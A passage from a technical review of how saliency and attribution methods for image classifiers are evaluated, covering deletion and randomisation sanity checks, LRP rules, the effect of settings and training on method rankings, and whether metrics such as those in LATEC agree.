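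The same reasoning helps explain why BagNet-33 had the highest score in the study. It reached 0.797 and a ResNet-50 built from B-cos layers reached 0.314, each with its own built-in maps. BagNet-33 classifies small pieces of the photograph separately and averages the results, so deleting a patch removes little more than that patch's own contribution. Single deletions therefore capture nearly everything the network computes, and its built-in map shows the contributions directly. The high score suggests that the measure works when the answer is nearly known. It also suggests that much of the shortfall on the standard ResNet-50 may come from interactions between patches, which no list of 16 numbers can express. BagNet-33's simplicity reduces its accuracy, which is 68.4% after fine-tuning.

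### Trivial maps that win

Some popular measures multiply the photograph by the map, which keeps only the highlighted parts bright, instead of deleting parts of the photograph step by step. Average Drop is the relative fall in the class probability after this multiplication, and lower is better. A map of all ones leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score of 0. Complexity is the average attribution after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. Lower is again better, so a map of all zeros gets the best possible score.

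ADCC was meant to stop such tricks by combining both measures with coherency, the correlation between a map and a second map made from the multiplied photograph. It is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − Complexity and 1 − Average Drop. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* found a way round it with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. The result is a fainter copy of the whole photograph, which a classifier can often still recognise. If the drop is 0.1 and the second map is the same as the first, ADCC is

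3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map scored about the same as real activation-based methods on Average Drop and ADCC. It scored low on ROAD because almost all its pixels are tied, so removing the "most important" ones does no more damage than removing the "least important".

The same work also tested the measures on images where the right region was known. Classifiers learned to recognise geometric shapes placed on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class. Average Drop agreed least with the known answers. The best measure was ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop. On a second synthetic dataset, of artificial birds, ROAD alone did about as well as ARCC.

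A centred blob could also do fairly well on an ordinary deletion curve, because deleting pixels in the order it ranks them would remove many objects early. Deletion tests therefore need control maps as much as localisation tests do, but the ViT-B/16 comparison by Schinagl and colleagues includes no control maps.

### Scrambling the network

Randomisation tests catch the blob at once, because it stays the same whatever happens to the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They did this in two ways:

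- Cascading randomisation starts at the output and works down, scrambling one more layer at each step until no trained weights are left.
- Independent randomisation scrambles a single layer and leaves the rest as trained.

On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, plain gradient maps changed quickly as layers were randomised from the top down. Guided backpropagation, and its product with Grad-CAM, hardly changed however much of the network was random. In maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a junco remained visible after many layers were randomised, because both methods multiply by the input. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high for absolute values, but with the signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

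Adebayo and colleagues also count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. Their SSIM results are less clear, since on Inception v3 Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers changed, but their corrected maps were still insensitive to the last layer.

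A second experiment scrambled the training labels instead of the weights. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. A faithful map for such a network should look different from one for a network trained on the true labels, since the network has learned no real connection between image and label. For handwritten digits, the gradient maps did change substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, which a reader could find convincing.

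### Why some rules ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the weight test to more propagation-based methods, using 200 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The z-plus rule, excitation backpropagation and several related rules failed the test. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were practically the same. Only the maps from DeepLIFT and LRP-0, which amounts to input times gradient, still depended on the last layers.

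The reason is that the z-plus rule passes back only positive shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. For "cat" all the relevance starts on the first neuron, and for "dog" on the second:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
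| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

Passing relevance back through a layer generally means multiplying it by a matrix. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into the same pattern and changes only its strength. The last layers decide between the classes, but by the time the relevance reaches the pixels, they can change only the brightness of the whole map.

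Negative shares keep the relevance for different classes apart. If each neuron sends 1.5 to the neuron below it and −0.5 to the other, the relevance for "cat" after five layers is 16.5 and −15.5, and for "dog" it is the reverse. But the values grow large, with opposite signs, which may explain why rules with strong negative terms give noisy maps. DeepLIFT passes because its positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, it failed as well. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, since it sets negative signals to zero on the way back.

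This seems to conflict with the mosaics, where Rao and colleagues found that LRP with mainly the z-plus rule usually picked the right photograph. Mixing LRP rules probably explains the difference. Sixt and colleagues tried LRP-0 in the last, fully connected layers of VGG-16 and alpha-beta rules in the convolutional layers. The maps then responded to changes in the last layers, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer, while the fine pattern within each area stayed the same. That is enough to choose between four photographs, but not to justify reading anything into which whisker or ear the map picks out. The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, where the last layers draw on large areas of the image.

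*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such theories describe known failures but don't predict new ones. It proposes that these maps represent the input information used in the decision. They would then be partial reconstructions of the photograph, useful for seeing what information the network used but not for scoring how much each part of the image contributed.

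### Objections to the randomisation test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two results for guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP. These methods do badly when the network's weights are randomised from the top layer down. But Binder and colleagues also replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. On average, this lowered the class probability much more when these methods chose the patches than when the plain gradient, input times gradient or integrated gradients did.

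They trace part of the gap to the similarity measure, SSIM, which is close to 0 for two maps of strong, unrelated noise. If both maps have a standard deviation of 0.2 in a window, SSIM there is at most 0.0009 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0009) = 0.01. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore score almost perfectly on the randomisation test without using the network. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

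Binder and colleagues also argue that scrambling the top of a network changes less than one might expect. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. For two equally large groups of inputs to a neuron, one at least ten times as strong as the other, their formula gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around the scrambled layer. After they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits were still strongly correlated with the originals, so a map that stayed the same was still accurate.

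They conclude that the test should only pass or fail methods, not rank the ones that pass. This seems right, but their contradiction is weaker evidence for guided backpropagation than it looks. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object. A map that marks this object for every class will do well when the experimenter deletes its top patches, even though it can't help explain why the network chose "beagle" over "English foxhound".

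Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity of maps before and after training to the choice of task. If a photograph contains one centred object, an untrained network may already respond to it most, so similar maps are not evidence about the method. To rule this out, they built a task in which each image joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from the first group of classes determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for an untrained network and for one that had not been fine-tuned.

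Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the network to some extent. This doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because fine-tuning can change every layer, and the dependence may come entirely from the early layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to tell methods apart.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacement tests that address the objections about noise and layer order. Both can randomise the network from the bottom layer up, so that no trained features remain in the lower layers to affect the output.

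The smooth version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it with the corresponding map from the scrambled network. On ImageNet, this made gradient-based methods look worse and barely changed the results for guided backpropagation and z-plus. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore biased the original test, but removing some of it narrowed the gap by only about a tenth.

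The efficient version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the attribution values into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much this rises when the whole network is random:

score = (ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network)

If 70% of a map's values fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the other three, the entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads its values evenly, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet and two collections of small images. No method was best throughout, and no method's maps became as random as the network they explained.

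The histogram ignores where the values are. A map that moved from the fish to the gravel when the network was scrambled would have the same histogram as before, so it would score 0, just like a map that hadn't changed. The efficient version therefore removes the bias towards noise but can fail to detect the change that the original test was designed to catch.

### What a pass or a failure implies

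| Result | If the map localises well | If the map is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting its top pixels barely lowers the score | The classifier may rely on something else, or may have a spare copy of the evidence | It may be consistently marking the wrong pixels |
| Deleting them lowers the score sharply | The marked object matters, though perhaps equally for other classes | The stability isn't that of an arbitrary fixed map |
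| It stays the same for a fully random network | The agreement with the object comes from the photograph | The stability comes from the photograph or the method |
| It changes for a random network | It depends on the network, but may still mark the wrong pixels | It isn't constant, but smoothing may have removed real detail |

The third row is the most decisive if the random network's output has changed and the trained network's correct map is unlikely to resemble an untrained network's. A method that fails then can't explain what the network learned, however neatly it outlines the object. A failure means less when only the top layers are random. The method might still show which details the early layers detected, but not why the network scored one class above another.

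SmoothGrad illustrates the last row. It roughly halved the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients and raised the plain gradient's attribution share inside ImageNet-S masks. But when Hesse and colleagues tested it, SmoothGrad cut the in-domain score of integrated gradients from 0.196 to 0.049 and lowered the score of every other method they combined it with. They take this as a sign that SmoothGrad makes maps less correct. The in-domain score covers only single patches, and their maps differed from those in the localisation and stability experiments. Still, the result is evidence that some of what SmoothGrad averages away is real information about the classifier, and that a method can improve on localisation and stability while becoming less faithful.

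## Which choices by the experimenter change the ranking?

Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients can move the method up or down a ranking, and so can the experimenter's other choices. These include which layer the map explains, whether to blur the map, which reference input or propagation rule to use, and which network and photographs to test. Few of these choices have one correct setting, so it matters how much each changes the scores.

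### The layer

Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients goes back to the pixels. In principle, any method can start from any layer if one splits the network in two:

S(x) = h(F(x))

The experimenter chooses a layer at which to split the network into two parts, F and h. F turns the photograph x into that layer's feature maps, and h turns the feature maps into the logit. The experimenter treats F(x) as the input, explains only h, and enlarges the resulting attribution map to the size of the photograph. Rao and colleagues did this at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-152. They scored the attribution maps on GridPG, the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell of a mosaic.

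Integrated gradients and input times gradient scored near chance at the input, but their scores rose steadily with depth, and at the final layer both localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM localised poorly when it was applied at the input instead. On VGG19, it and most other activation-based methods highlighted edges in all four cells there, and their median scores were below that of a uniform map. The same trends appeared on all seven networks that Rao and colleagues tested.

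On ResNet-152, the agreement at the final layer follows from the mathematics. This network averages its last feature maps over N positions and then applies a linear layer with weights w_k, so the gradient for feature map k is w_k / N at every position. Input times gradient, summed over the feature maps, therefore gives position i

A_i = Σ_k F_k,i × w_k / N

This is also Grad-CAM's formula before its final ReLU, and the ReLU makes little difference here because GridPG counts only positive values. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gives the same result because the gradient is constant along its path, so the three methods are effectively the same at this layer. The similar scores on VGG19 are more informative because that network has several nonlinear layers after its last feature maps.

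A final-layer map also explains much less of the network, because it shows which positions the last few operations used but not which pixels caused the activity there. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which maps computed closer to the input explain more of the network but often localise poorly.

### Blurring

The experimenter can also compute the map at the input and then blur it. Rao and colleagues used a Gaussian filter K pixels wide, with a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG19 with K = 257, integrated gradients at the input scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM at the final layer. But this much blurring removes fine detail. The standard deviation is 64 pixels and each photograph in the mosaic is only 224 pixels wide, so the map can locate the right photograph but not a dog's ear. Blurring also spreads some attribution across the borders between photographs, which slightly lowers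 the DiFull score.

The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same mosaics as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the GridPG scores of each input-level method and those of final-layer Grad-CAM:

| Filter width | Integrated gradients, VGG19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet-152 | Input times gradient, VGG19 | Input times gradient, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
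| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Blurring did little to improve input times gradient on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature using averages from training. The standard VGG19 lacks it, so they tested a version with it added, and blurring no longer systematically improved input times gradient.

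To see why, add up input times gradient over the whole image of a ReLU network:

Σ_i x_i × ∂S/∂x_i = S(x) − b(x)

Here b(x) is the part of the logit that comes from biases. If b(x) is small, blurring the map approximates a local sum and shows how much each area contributed to the logit. Batch normalisation adds constants throughout the network, and Rao and colleagues argue that these carry much of the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class. The map doesn't assign the bias contribution to any pixel, so blurring can't recover it.

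Integrated gradients did improve with blurring on ResNet-18, which has batch normalisation. This is probably because the method's attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), and the reference input's logit, S(x′), is the same for every photograph, whereas b(x) varies.

### The LRP rule

LRP's high GridPG score depends on γ, the setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Rao and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, along with the z-plus rule, which is the limit as γ grows. The maps localised poorly for values up to 0.01, especially at the input, but localised well at every layer for higher values.

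The explanation by Rao and colleagues is that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs from the final layer, where the map already localises well. Suppose the target cell has a relevance of 6 at the final layer and a neighbouring cell has −4. GridPG counts only the 6, so the score is 1. Now suppose that, under LRP-0, each neuron passes 1.5 times its relevance to one neuron below it and −0.5 times to another, all within the same cell. The totals of positive and negative relevance become:

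| Layers passed | Target cell | Neighbouring cell | GridPG, LRP-0 | GridPG, z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 0 | 0 and −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 and −3 | 2 and −6 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 and −9 | 6 and −10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 and −21 | 14 and −18 | 0.66 | 1 |

The z-plus rule passes on only positive shares, so the relevance in the neighbouring cell stays negative and the score stays at 1. LRP-0 keeps the information, since the relevance in the two cells still sums to 6 and −4 respectively in every row, but the GridPG score doesn't show this because it discards negative relevance. The high score for z-plus therefore reflects how well the final layer localises more than how well the rule follows the layers in between.

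As the rewritten DiFull network showed, z-plus can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because it leaves out negative contributions even where they cancel positive ones. Users face this problem whenever they apply LRP to a network with batch normalisation. They can merge each normalisation layer into its neighbour, as Rao and colleagues did, or turn it into a separate convolution. This choice may change the map even though it doesn't change the classifier's output.

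### Reference inputs, patch sizes and sample counts

The choice of reference input changed whether integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on Hesse and colleagues' in-domain score. This score compares a map with the drops in the logit when single patches are missing. Integrated gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM with random values as the reference and lower with zeros. Random values instead lowered RISE's score, from 0.131 with its usual black fill to 0.065, so giving every method the same reference would not make the comparison neutral. The best reference also depends on the images, since integrated gradients did better with the black reference on synthetic pictures of birds.

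*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested how sensitive seven methods are to their settings. Its simplest example is a tennis ball on a blank background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, occlusion squares of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large squares marked an area bigger than the ball. The right size for the square therefore depends on the size of the object, which varies from photograph to photograph.

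In tests on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, making a 53-pixel square one pixel larger or smaller left the occlusion maps nearly identical. On ordinary networks, however, the standard deviation of the localisation error for a single photograph was still about 10% of its mean.

Variation like this can average out over a dataset, so Bansal and colleagues also compared average scores. The standard deviation of LIME's average insertion score was 130.5 times as large when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the random seed. The seed therefore matters mainly when reading a single map, while the number of superpixels could change LIME's rank.

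The best settings also depend on the network. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared nine methods on 12 convolutional networks. They tuned the perturbation-based methods separately for each network on 250 photographs that they didn't use for the main tests:

| Setting | Best value, five ordinary networks | Best value, five adversarially trained networks |
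|---|---|---|
| Width of RISE's mask grid, in cells | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 |
| Number of LIME superpixels | 40 or 50 | 20 to 50 |
| Search steps for Meaningful Perturbation | 400 or 500 | 10 |

Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area that, when blurred, removes the evidence for the class. It runs for 500 steps by default, but 10 steps work best for the adversarially trained networks. People mostly chose default settings by testing on ordinary networks, so using the defaults everywhere may not give a fair comparison.

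### Signed or absolute values

Taking absolute values lowered the in-domain score of integrated gradients with a random reference from 0.255 to 0.125, but raised that of input times gradient from 0.070 to 0.103. Hesse and colleagues conclude that absolute values hurt the better methods on this score. The usual deletion test, where higher is better, favoured absolute values. Taking them raised the score of integrated gradients with a zero reference from 0.162 to 0.264.

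Signed values show which areas raised the logit on balance, and absolute values show which areas had a large effect in either direction, so each is useful for some purpose. But a comparison that uses absolute values for one family of methods and signed values for another may reflect this difference as well as differences between the methods.

### Logit or probability

The gradient of a class probability depends on the logits of all the classes:

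∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_j p_j × ∂z_j/∂x_i)

Computing a gradient map for a class's probability instead of its logit can change the order in which the map ranks pixels. Suppose the classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.6 and "English foxhound" 0.4. Brightening one pixel raises both logits at a rate of 2. Brightening another raises the beagle logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the foxhound logit at the same rate. A gradient map for the beagle logit gives the pixels 2 and 1. A map for the beagle probability gives them 0.6 × (2 − 2) = 0 and 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48. The order reverses because the first pixel is equally strong evidence for both breeds, while the second is evidence for a beagle rather than a foxhound.

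Hesse and colleagues found that explaining the probability rather than the logit lowered the in-domain score of almost every method on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But the score compares maps with drops in the logit, so a map that explains the probability is scored against a different output. The result is a good reason to explain the logit in this test, but weaker evidence that maps for the probability are generally worse.

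### The network's design

Hesse and colleagues also changed the network while keeping the test the same. In-domain scores fell as the network deepened from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and most fell as ResNet-50 became wider. Removing batch normalisation raised the score of every method they examined, and removing the remaining biases raised almost all of them further. Without batch normalisation or biases, ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 76.9% for the standard version.

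These changes affected the level of the scores more than the order of the methods, which stayed fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 except at the top. Grad-CAM and a close variant tended to come first on networks where scores were high, and integrated gradients with a random reference came first where they were low. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the final layer may be enough to explain a simpler network, while a more complex one requires a method that covers all the layers.

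### Adversarial training

How the network was trained can change the ranking much more. Nourelahi and colleagues ran the pointing game, which uses only a map's highest pixel, on 2,000 random photographs and on 2,000 that both versions of a network classified correctly. The results for ResNet-50, in percent, were:

| Training and photographs | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | RISE | LIME |
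|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 64.75 | 70.90 | 86.15 | 89.60 | 73.45 |
| Adversarial, random | 81.80 | 81.35 | 83.95 | 82.05 | 64.70 |
| Ordinary, correctly classified | 64.50 | 72.30 | 91.95 | 93.20 | 81.05 |
| Adversarial, correctly classified | 86.15 | 86.65 | 91.95 | 92.05 | 78.80 |

LIME ranks above the plain gradient on the ordinary network but below it on the adversarially trained one, for both sets of photographs. Across the networks, adversarial training significantly improved localisation for gradient-based methods but not for activation-based or perturbation-based ones.

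Smoother gradients are a better explanation for the adversarially trained network's result than greater use of the object. Bansal and colleagues found that gradient maps of adversarially trained networks show visible outlines of objects and change far less when noise is added to the photograph. Greater use of the object is probably not the cause, since other work found that adversarial training makes ResNets use the background more.

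Adversarial training cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 56.25%, but gradient-based methods can also improve without such a loss in accuracy. Nourelahi and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, which had an accuracy of 77.31%. With this model, integrated gradients scored 81.55% on the random photographs.

On a second network trained on such a mixture, Grad-CAM scored 60.25% on the random photographs and its forerunner CAM scored 85.55%. The two methods should have the same highest pixel on a ResNet-50, as explained above, and on the ordinary network they scored 86.15% and 86.20%. The 25-point gap therefore probably comes from the code or its settings.

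Adversarial training also lowers a network's confidence, which distorts deletion and insertion scores. On correctly classified photographs, mean confidence was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. Nourelahi and colleagues found that, for every family of methods, adversarially trained networks did better on deletion and ordinary ones did better on insertion. Lower probabilities would produce this pattern if they reduced the area under both curves.

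### Training the same network again

Even two networks with the same design, data and accuracy can give different maps. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing. The networks in a set differed in their initial weights, the order of the training data, the random dropping of neurons during training, or all three. On CIFAR-10 the networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

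The overlap between two networks' maps is how many of the highest-scoring pixel values they share, and it was measured only when both networks predicted the same class. Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order did for the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, though the difference was small on images. Restricting the comparison to networks with more similar accuracies barely changed the overlap. Two equally accurate networks may use different evidence, so maps that differ could both be right.

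Apicella and colleagues didn't test whether retraining changes the ranking of methods, and their images were much smaller than ImageNet photographs. Hesse and colleagues compared rankings on five ResNet-50s fine-tuned with different seeds and found rank correlations of at least 0.996. However, all five started from the same pre-trained weights, so the experiment left out variation in starting weights, which mattered most in Apicella and colleagues' study. Most ImageNet comparisons also leave it out, because they use one downloaded copy of each network.

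### The photographs

Nourelahi and colleagues left out photographs with more than one bounding box, and those whose box covered over half the image, because methods are hard to tell apart when the object is large. The winner on an adversarially trained MobileNet-v2 depended on which of their two sets of photographs they used. RISE beat integrated gradients by 91.00% to 84.55% on correctly classified photographs but lost by 74.75% to 78.50% on randomly chosen ones.

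This network classifies only 50.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. RISE weights its masks by the class probability, so if that probability stays close to zero whatever the mask hides, the map may mostly reflect the random choice of masks. On the ordinary MobileNet-v2, which is 71.88% accurate, RISE ranked first on both sets.

Rao and colleagues used a stricter filter for their mosaics, a confidence threshold of 0.99. The adversarially trained MobileNet-v2 had a mean confidence of only 0.41 on photographs it classified correctly, so few images would pass this threshold. Hesse and colleagues criticise the similar practice of evaluating only the 250 correctly classified images with the highest confidence, because these may not represent the rest.

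### One experiment, two winners

The scores that Hesse and colleagues report for ResNet-50 contain a reversal between a gradient-based and a perturbation-based method. It depends only on whether one keeps the signs in the integrated gradients map. Four patches are enough to show how this can happen:

| Patch | Drop in logit | Positive attribution | Negative attribution | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
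|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |

The signed sums rank the patches in the same order as the drops, so the rank correlation is 1. The absolute sums put patch 3 first and patch 2 last, which gives a correlation of 0. A RISE map that only swapped patches 2 and 3 would score 0.8, below the signed map but above the absolute one.

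The published scores follow the same pattern:

| Integrated gradients map | Score | Against RISE with black fill (0.131) | Against RISE with random fill (0.065) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference, signed | 0.196 | Wins | Wins |
| Zero reference, absolute | 0.111 | Loses | Wins |
| Random reference, signed | 0.255 | Wins | Wins |
| Random reference, absolute | 0.125 | Loses | Wins |

With RISE's usual black fill, a researcher who took absolute values of the attributions would recommend RISE, but keeping the signs would change the recommendation to integrated gradients, on the same network and the same 50,000 photographs. Both choices are defensible. Keeping the signs makes sense because the drops in the logit also have signs, while taking absolute values is common practice and improves integrated gradients on the usual deletion test.

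## Do different metrics and studies agree on a ranking?

Dropping the signs from one map reversed the order of integrated gradients and RISE on a single metric. Researchers now use dozens of metrics, and several studies have tested whether the same methods score best on all of them.

### Twenty metrics on the same maps

LATEC, the 2024 benchmark by Klein and colleagues, scores 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity (how few pixels a map concentrates on), but none measures localisation. LATEC covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset, many of them on 3D scans and point clouds. Only 2,700 use images, including 900 that use ImageNet. The main image rankings pool ImageNet with retina scans and aerial photographs, using 50 images per dataset, two convolutional networks and a transformer.

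Raw scores can't sensibly be averaged across metrics, because some metrics range from −1 to 1 and others have no upper limit. Klein and colleagues therefore compare ranks instead. For each metric, they take a method's median score on every pairing of network and dataset, average these medians and rank the methods. They then compute the mean and standard deviation of each method's ranks across the metrics. If one method ranks 2, 2 and 2 on three metrics and another ranks 1, 1 and 4, both have a mean rank of 2, but the standard deviations are 0 and 1.4. The second method is better for anyone who cares only about the first two metrics.

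The robustness ranks for images include several conflicts of this kind. Continuity, the one metric here not described earlier, slides the photograph sideways and records how the map changes:

| Method | Local Lipschitz estimate | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative stability (input, output, representation) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 |
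| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 14 | 2 | 8, 7, 8 | 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14 | 15 | 16 | 10, 10, 9 | 12.3 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17, 17, 17 | 14.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16, 16, 16 | 14.5 |

Integrated gradients is the most robust method on two metrics and ranks between 11th and 13th on the other four. The six metrics give about three distinct rankings. Across all 17 methods, the ranks from the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity have a correlation of 0.94, and the three relative measures give almost identical ranks. But the correlation between the ranks from the local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability is −0.04.

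Differences in how concentrated the maps are probably explain much of this split. LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, input times gradient and guided backpropagation have the most concentrated maps in LATEC. They take five of the top six places on both the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but places 11 to 15 on all three relative measures. A map of mostly near-zero values can't change much in absolute terms, but the relative measures inflate its changes, so the same maps can accurately be ranked first on one measure and 12th on another.

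The mean rank also counts relative stability three times. If the three groups of metrics were weighted equally, Expected Gradients would still rank first, with a mean rank of 5.0, but Grad-CAM++ would replace LIME and Kernel SHAP in last place, with 13.4.

The poor results for LIME and Kernel SHAP also call for caution because Klein and colleagues fitted each explanation from only 10 altered copies of the image, while LIME's default is 1,000. They divided each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 squares at the usual ImageNet size, each with its own weight. The model's responses to 10 copies can't determine 196 weights, so much of the instability probably comes from the random draw of copies. LATEC's result is good evidence that 10 samples are too few for these methods, but only weak evidence against the methods in general.

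### Agreement compared with chance

If metrics agree about a method, its ranks should vary less than random ranks. Random ranks from 1 to 17 have a standard deviation of about 4.9, while the six robustness ranks of integrated gradients have a standard deviation of 5.2. Klein and colleagues tested for agreement on every pairing of network and dataset with Levene's test, which compares variances. For images, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference inputs. They did so in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients.

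About 10% of cases would pass this test by chance. But a test on six ranks can easily miss real agreement, so the 73% of cases that fail don't prove that the metrics ranked these methods at random. Metrics can also agree that a method did badly, as most do about Kernel SHAP.

Occlusion never passed the test on faithfulness. It ranked third on region perturbation, which removes whole squares, but 15th on deletion, which removes single pixels. Klein and colleagues point out that region perturbation nearly repeats what occlusion does to make its map. They also found that metrics that work in similar ways tend to give similar rankings. ROAD, designed to fix the unnatural images in deletion tests, correlated negatively with deletion. A study that uses three variants of deletion may therefore find agreement that would disappear if it added ROAD.

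### Agreement about photographs and agreement about methods

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability checks from psychological testing. One check asks whether a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image, and uses Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

If the observed disagreement is 80% of what chance would produce, α is 0.2. A second check asks whether a metric's scores for different methods rise and fall together from image to image. A third asks whether different metrics score the same maps similarly. Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on one CIFAR-10 network. They found that the metrics could be unreliable on individual maps and didn't all measure the same notion of faithfulness. Details such as the colour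 used to replace removed pixels also affected the results.

Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 methods and eight datasets, including 256 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Most metrics again correlated weakly with each other, but versions of the same metric that filled the removed pixels differently usually agreed well. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.87 between deletion with a constant colour and deletion with blur, but only 0.54 between insertion with a constant colour and insertion with random colours.

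Gevaert and colleagues calculated these correlations across photographs for one attribution method at a time, then averaged over the methods. A low value means that a method's score for a photograph on one metric is a poor predictor of its score on the other. Two metrics could have zero correlation across photographs and still rank the methods identically. For example, Grad-CAM could beat LIME by the same margin on every photograph under both metrics, while the photographs on which both methods score poorly differ between the metrics. The weak correlations are therefore a reason not to trust one metric's score for a single map, but they don't by themselves show that the metrics rank methods differently.

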